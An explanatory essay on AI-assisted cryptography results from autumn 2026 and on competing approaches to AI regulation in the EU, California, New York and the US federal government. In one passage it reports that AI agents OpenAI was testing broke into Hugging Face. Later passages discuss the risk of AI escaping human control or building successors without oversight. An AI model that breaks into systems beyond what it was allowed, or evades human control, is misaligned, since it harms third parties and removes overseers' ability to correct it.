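On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the company used unreleased versions of its model Claude. One paper describes a new quantum attack on some patterned lattices, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

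Anthropic had shown the results on 16 November to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), 21 specialists who serve in a personal capacity. The group released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the day the papers came out. It concludes that the new attack requires far more computation against NIST's two lattice standards than the best older attacks, which were already impractical. Even for the smallest versions of the standards, the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits.

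The attack means that enlarging these schemes in a particular way would increase their resistance to quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. NIST's standards reach their higher security levels in a different way, but CIRG still expected others to improve the attack soon and could not say whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards.

CIRG advised users to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. It told them to pick the highest security level their application could support and to design systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. It also recommended hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, added that people already using the standards should do nothing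 for now, since a rushed change was more likely to expose their data than the attack was.

On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's research and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to move to the standards faster, starting with the most critical systems.

Some of the reviewers were judging their own work. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a member of CIRG, helped design both lattice standards, and he and another member, Chris Peikert, co-wrote a 2012 paper that helped establish patterned lattices. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who worked on rival designs, criticises that paper on his cr.yp.to blog (2026) for resting its security proof on a family of lattices that he says no expert would now rely on. The new attack somewhat supports his general worry about structure. But CIRG also urged NIST to standardise more schemes with different designs,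 including less efficient ones, which a panel protecting its own designs would be unlikely to recommend.

### The findings nobody published

A second set of discoveries was more urgent. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. Those networks already faced a deadline on 1 January (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

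Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some existing encryption. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different principles. The standards NIST had developed to defend against quantum computers therefore also defended against AI-assisted mathematics. This was partly luck, since the mathematics behind the new standards could have had the same weaknesses, but it also depended on NIST's eight years of work on replacements.

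Neither the companies nor the agencies named the weak systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's instructions that the most common elliptic curves are probably affected. If he is right, many of today's hybrids offer less protection than their users think, because they pair ML-KEM with one of those curves. An attacker who could break the curve would then only have to break ML-KEM. A hybrid of ML-KEM and HQC would not have that problem, which is a good argument for finishing HQC sooner.

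The secrecy may also have slowed NIST down. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks had been going on since the summer, and that the companies had told the NSA and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Yet the October timetable allowed the old algorithms until 2035. It is unclear whether anyone had warned the people who wrote it. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's December statement named no algorithms and seemed to cover only the published lattice research. He also reports NIST's promise of a "more aggressive" timetable.

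### The pace of 2026

Two other results that autumn came from outside lattice research. The first concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation found by its AI. Anthropic posted its own refutation, based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found ten days earlier.

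For years, researchers had argued that other problems were hard by showing that, if the hypothesis was true, those problems had no fast solution. These arguments no longer prove anything, although the problems may still be hard. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that people had posted simpler proofs within days. By the end of November, someone had also used the refutation to find slightly faster attacks on patterned lattices with ordinary computers. CIRG mentions these attacks in a footnote and treats them as separate from Anthropic's result.

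The RSA records were a feat of engineering, in which AI coding agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had been 829 bits long. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the help of an AI coding agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 on 19 September. The jump looks larger than it was, because few people in the previous six years had been willing to devote so much computing time to a record. Most RSA keys in use are 2,048 bits long and remain far out of reach of this method, but Weis warned that organisations with large data centres could now break 1,024-bit keys.

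A standards agency would need to respond differently to each of the three cases. It can answer faster factoring by requiring longer keys, as NIST has done before. If the hypothesis were disproved, the agency would mostly lose reasons for confidence, and it would have to check which of its assumptions relied on the hypothesis. A new attack on a family of schemes may require a replacement from outside the family, which takes years to develop.

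### Why encryption was a favourable case

NIST knew in 2016 that an encryption scheme fails if someone can read a message or forge a signature without the key, even though it could not know who would do this or how. The doctors who studied leaded petrol in 1925 did not have such a clear test for failure.

Cryptographers could also check the new results unusually fast. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that the lattice proofs were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The reviewers could therefore spend their two weeks working out what the attack meant. AI-designed drugs and materials have no equivalent of Lean, and learning whether they are safe can take years of trials.

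Anthropic gave the two weeks as a courtesy. A foreign intelligence service that found the same attack would have had strong reason to keep it secret. Open review also depends on researchers' freedom to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. CIRG asked the AI companies to disclose which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them. VandeHei reports that the government instead asked the companies to pause such work, and The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes possible rules that would require security clearances for it.

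Installing the replacements takes longer than any of this. Products for federal use must pass NIST's tests, and a NIST official told CyberScoop that the agency had made its progress "in spite of the loss" of staff. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else and have plenty of engineers. They had planned to spend several years switching their own systems, and even after moving the schedule up, they did not expect to finish until the first half of 2027.

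## AI laws and proposals, 2024–2026: wait, build capacity or restrict now

Legislators writing AI laws have had no test of failure as clear as the one cryptographers use, and the technology kept changing while they drafted. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it sorted AI systems mainly by what people would use them for. Large language models did not fit these categories, because one company trains the model and others use it for thousands of purposes. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its research service updated in October 2026, Parliament and the Council of member governments added a chapter on general-purpose models before the Act became law in 2024.

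The EU has since amended the Act. California and New York have passed narrower laws, and in September 2026 six companies signed a nonbinding accord with the White House. People who agree that nobody can foresee AI's effects still disagree about whether governments should wait, prepare or restrict AI now.

### The threshold in the European law

The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, considering evidence such as the model's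 test results and number of users.

A fixed computing threshold goes out of date quickly. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then after three years a developer could match the models legislators had in mind with 1/27 of the threshold amount. Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem, because more developers cross the threshold with models that no longer worry anyone.

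The Commission can therefore change the threshold in response to developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It must first consult experts from the member states. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. The Commission can use the same procedure to add to the list of high-risk uses, but only in areas the Act already names, such as employment and education.

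Only Parliament and the Council can go further, and the 2024 Act requires reviews that should prompt them to do so. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, and must report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, note that the Act has won praise for these arrangements, but they point out that the chapter regulates models rather than the companies that make them. It is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. As a rule of thumb, guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 make a firm that modifies someone else's model responsible for a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission can rewrite those guidelines, but regulating by company would require a new law.

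Most of the practical detail is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies and others. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Developers of the most capable models must write a framework for managing risks and a report on each model, and must send some of these documents to the Commission's AI Office. The Office is supposed to encourage updates to the code as the technology develops, but the Act sets no deadline for them. The code is easier to revise than the Act but gives companies less protection than formal European standards would, because only those standards create a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

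### Sixteen extra months

The first large revision of the EU's AI Act happened because the technical standards supporting it were late. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August, so companies were facing legal duties without the standards they needed to work out how to comply.

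In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The draft would have started the duties for high-risk systems once the standards were ready, or on a final date if they were not. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. These are easier for companies to plan around, but if the standards are still late, the duties will again start before the standards are ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the standards.

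The amendment to the EU AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties would have begun, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the rules for uses such as sorting job applications from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed, from August 2027 to August 2028, the rules for AI that the Act covers because it is built into products with their own EU safety rules. The amendment added a ban, in force from December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

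Eight months from proposal to law is quick for the EU, but postponing a rule is probably the easiest kind of revision, because legislators do not have to agree on what the rule should be. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but the state does not dictate what the plan contains. A company must review its plan every year. It can change the plan at will but must publish any important change, with its reasons,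 within 30 days.

Only the legislature can change the threshold or the law's main definitions, but the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update those definitions in light of new technology, scientific research and international standards. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. By then the state will also have its own evidence, because developers must report serious safety incidents to its emergency office, normally within 15 days.

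New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Under terms that the governor and legislators agreed on in December 2025, developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish annual reports and can write detailed rules, so the state should be able to adjust some requirements without passing another law.

Winter and Bullock use an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, to illustrate the danger of fixing numbers in a statute. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained the base for one of the best models of the time, and the final run apparently cost less than $6 million. Earlier drafts of the bill had let an agency define which models were covered. Legislators probably added the cost limit to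 reassure small firms that the law would never apply to them, and a limit that officials could lower would have been less reassuring.

### The White House Accord

The White House took a different course with its Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, give oversight staff real authority, hire outside auditors and have an independent committee of each board review the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) but announced no means of enforcing it.

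The Accord had no dates at first. The companies and a government task force agreed on some nine weeks later, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
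| A published plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic company standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| A board committee meeting (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit. The government and the companies can change the terms whenever they agree to, without any particular evidence, and a company can also withdraw. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the Accord as "a start", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. But Trump still opposes federal legislation, and a voluntary promise can make a law seem unnecessary, as the Ethyl company's promise did in 1926.

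### Waiting as an option

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that a gap between technology and law is often a reason to wait. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the idea from finance that an option has value in itself. Passing a law now uses up the regulator's option to act later, so the law's benefits have to exceed its direct costs plus the value of the flexibility it gives up.

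The downside of waiting is also smaller than it seems, he says, because many laws already apply to AI. He counts more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents. Regulators can use consumer protection law and order product recalls, and courts have decided many cases on discrimination by algorithms. A special AI statute is only one way to govern AI, and he thinks it is often the least efficient way in a fast-moving industry.

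Rinehart concedes that flexibility for regulators creates uncertainty for companies, which have to guess what the rules will be. But he thinks that badly designed state laws, rushed through to provide certainty, could leave everyone worse off. He answers critics who say the risks are too great to wait by arguing that existing powers are stronger than they suppose and that the federal government should handle speculative risks. He considers detection more important than prevention in dealing with the risk of human extinction.

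His count of 500 documents does not show that any of them covers a particular danger. Winter and Bullock give an example from April 2026, when Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. They think a company could probably have released a model like that to the public without warning and without breaking any law.

### Radical optionality

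Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, also want to avoid heavy regulation for now. But they think a government that simply waits will be unable to act well later. Their case rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that "transformative" AI, with effects at least comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring or how best to manage them.
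3. A technology of such power, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so society cannot start once the technology has arrived.

They take the first assumption as given. If it is right, they argue, governments should be willing to spend almost any amount on preparation, because even a measure that is 95 per cent likely to be useless would be worth the money. They consider the expense minor and worry more about harm to innovation.

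Winter and Bullock would first have developers publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details to a federal agency in confidence. Auditors would later check both. The law would protect employees who reported serious dangers, even when their employer had broken no rule. Congress would give a permanent legal basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models. Winter and Bullock say Britain's equivalent has about ten times the funding. They also propose a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency, and security standards to stop foreign governments from stealing models.

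They prefer that any rules that become necessary take effect only if a specified event occurs, and use definitions that an agency can update. They acknowledge that this gives unelected officials more power and that American courts have been limiting such delegation, so they propose keeping each power narrow and having elected politicians supervise it.

They doubt that governments can write good rules much earlier than this. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers soon made largely irrelevant, and contrast it with the government's "hands-off" treatment of the early internet. The internet example supports their view less than they suggest, because the FCC's rules for telephone companies helped the internet develop.

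### Amodei's waiting period and power to block

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants binding limits soon. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess a model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.

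The government could also forbid a company to release a model, or even to train it or use it internally, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions.

His other main proposal is that a significantly better model should not help to develop later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He thinks it would be dangerous for AI to build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that it may soon be able to. An outright ban would be hard to define, because developers already use AI for harmless parts of the work, such as writing code to filter data.

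A wait gains less time than its length, because researchers go on working with the older model. If the new one would make them *k* times as fast, a wait of *w* days sets them back by

*w*(1 − 1/*k*)

days. A 75-day wait costs 15 days if the new model would make research 25 per cent faster, and 37.5 days if it would double the speed. The rule therefore has little effect while AI adds little to research, and slows things more as AI takes over the work. A company might try to escape it by improving its models in small steps, none of them large enough to count as significant.

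Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend).

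### The case for a halt

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, supports most of Amodei's measures but thinks they are far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

His main premise is that nobody is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe. Using AI to speed up the safety research does not change his mind, because he considers the companies' plans for it vague. If the work will take many years, a delay of a few months cannot be enough. American companies lead Chinese ones by far less than many years, so a long slowdown probably requires an agreement with China. A pause would allow time to negotiate one and show that the United States was serious.

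Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he does not want to lose the benefits, which he thinks could include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland's plan partly addresses the point about rivals. If China refused any deal and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume work, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead, while the government tried to slow China by other means. This would limit the harm from a failed pause. But the American lead is short, and negotiators could use up much of it before they knew whether China would agree.

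### How much a delay costs

In the opening example of the plant, the case for waiting depended on how likely the opportunity to act was to disappear. Rinehart seems to think this is unlikely, since Congress can always pass a law later. Winter and Bullock think Congress could pass one but would have nobody competent to carry it out. Lifland thinks the opportunity may disappear altogether, because people might not be able to correct an AI system that had escaped their control.

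Some of the information Rinehart wanted to wait for has arrived since he wrote in February 2025. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Duball, the break-in set off the autumn's push for safety measures. Rinehart does not say what evidence would persuade him to use the option.

A defender of his view could reply that plaintiffs are already using existing law. OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in under an older California computer crime statute. The suit may compensate the victims and make other companies more careful. But the complaint also relies on SB 53, one of the new state laws, and Anthropic has told investors that it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots.

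Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time particular measures gain. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland uses a model to estimate that the same delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's researchers kept working. Both can be right, because Amodei is measuring what the company gives up commercially rather than the effect on safety, which is what Lifland measures.

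Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. He assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which is generous, and he stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. Still, they suggest that the waiting period would have a modest effect. The delay could matter a great deal if safety work needs a few more months, but it would help little if that work needs ten years.

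### Whether capacity needs binding rules

Rinehart prefers detection to prevention, but detection requires more than he acknowledges. To detect a dangerous model, officials need staff who understand it and information that only its developer has. Winter and Bullock propose to supply both. Their programme is more interventionist than it sounds, because its mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protections are binding rules, though they do not restrict what a company may build.

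Reporting rules could place a very light burden on companies. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock say this would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not oppose the basic idea. The government abandoned the proposal after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

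Winter and Bullock argue that keeping regulators ignorant is a poor way to prevent bad regulation, because an uninformed government is likely to act more harshly in an emergency. They admit that officials who have the information and the staff could look for reasons to regulate.

They reply similarly to people who would leave the task to industry. Companies may well write better safety standards than a government could, but they can't require a competitor to follow those standards. The White House Accord has this weakness. It also does less than a reporting law would to build the government's expertise, because the companies choose and hire the auditors, and their boards review the results.

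People who want a halt can object that information does not stop anything. Winter and Bullock answer that sweeping bans have no realistic chance of passing soon, and that people who favour them should support preparation in the meantime. This is reasonable as long as preparation does not replace the decision, as seems to have happened with the American road-safety agency's studies of its own rules.

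### Whether early rules can be undone

Rinehart fears, as do Winter and Bullock, that a premature law will stay in force after the reasons for it are gone. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a mistake in a federal statute could last for decades. Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to deregulation. In June 2025 a budget bill included a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, before Congress had passed any of its own. Winter and Bullock think this would have locked the country into having no rules at all. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

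The record since 2024 suggests that how hard a rule is to undo depends heavily on the kind of rule. A new president ended the federal reporting proposal almost at once. The EU took eight months to postpone part of a statute and kept its basic design, and the delay came too late for companies that had already paid to prepare. Legislators can make early rules easier to undo with a sunset clause or a definition that an agency controls, but businesses would then have less certainty, which is the drawback Rinehart identified.

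Supporters of restriction reply that a government can at least lift a pause. But a pause could create officials and interest groups who want it to continue, as Winter and Bullock warn about regulation in general. They also cite nuclear power, where they think excessive caution led countries to burn more coal and cost hundreds of thousands of lives. Despite that harm, countries could still build reactors later, whereas Lifland worries about a mistake that leaves nobody able to try again.

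Governments could misuse the power to block models. Winter and Bullock write that the Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over its position in a contract negotiation. They leave wider emergency powers out of their programme partly for this reason. Amodei proposes a fixed procedure to guard against such misuse. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing risk is too immature, but he would still rather have the government make them than the companies. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would presumably leave less room for dispute.

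### Who gains from waiting

The companies that build AI benefit most obviously from delaying regulation, since they can sell their products while the public carries part of the risk. But Rinehart points out that large companies often ask for regulation. He thinks Meta, for example, supports a federal law on children's apps mainly because complying with it would be cheaper than complying with many state laws and facing lawsuits.

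Critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. The company does have money at stake, as its shares began trading less than two weeks before Amodei published his outline. A rich company could also afford risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new one.

Other parts of the outline would burden Anthropic more. Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The waiting period could also hurt whichever company is ahead. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day trial does, the leader could not use its best model for research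 during the wait, while its rivals could use theirs to catch up.
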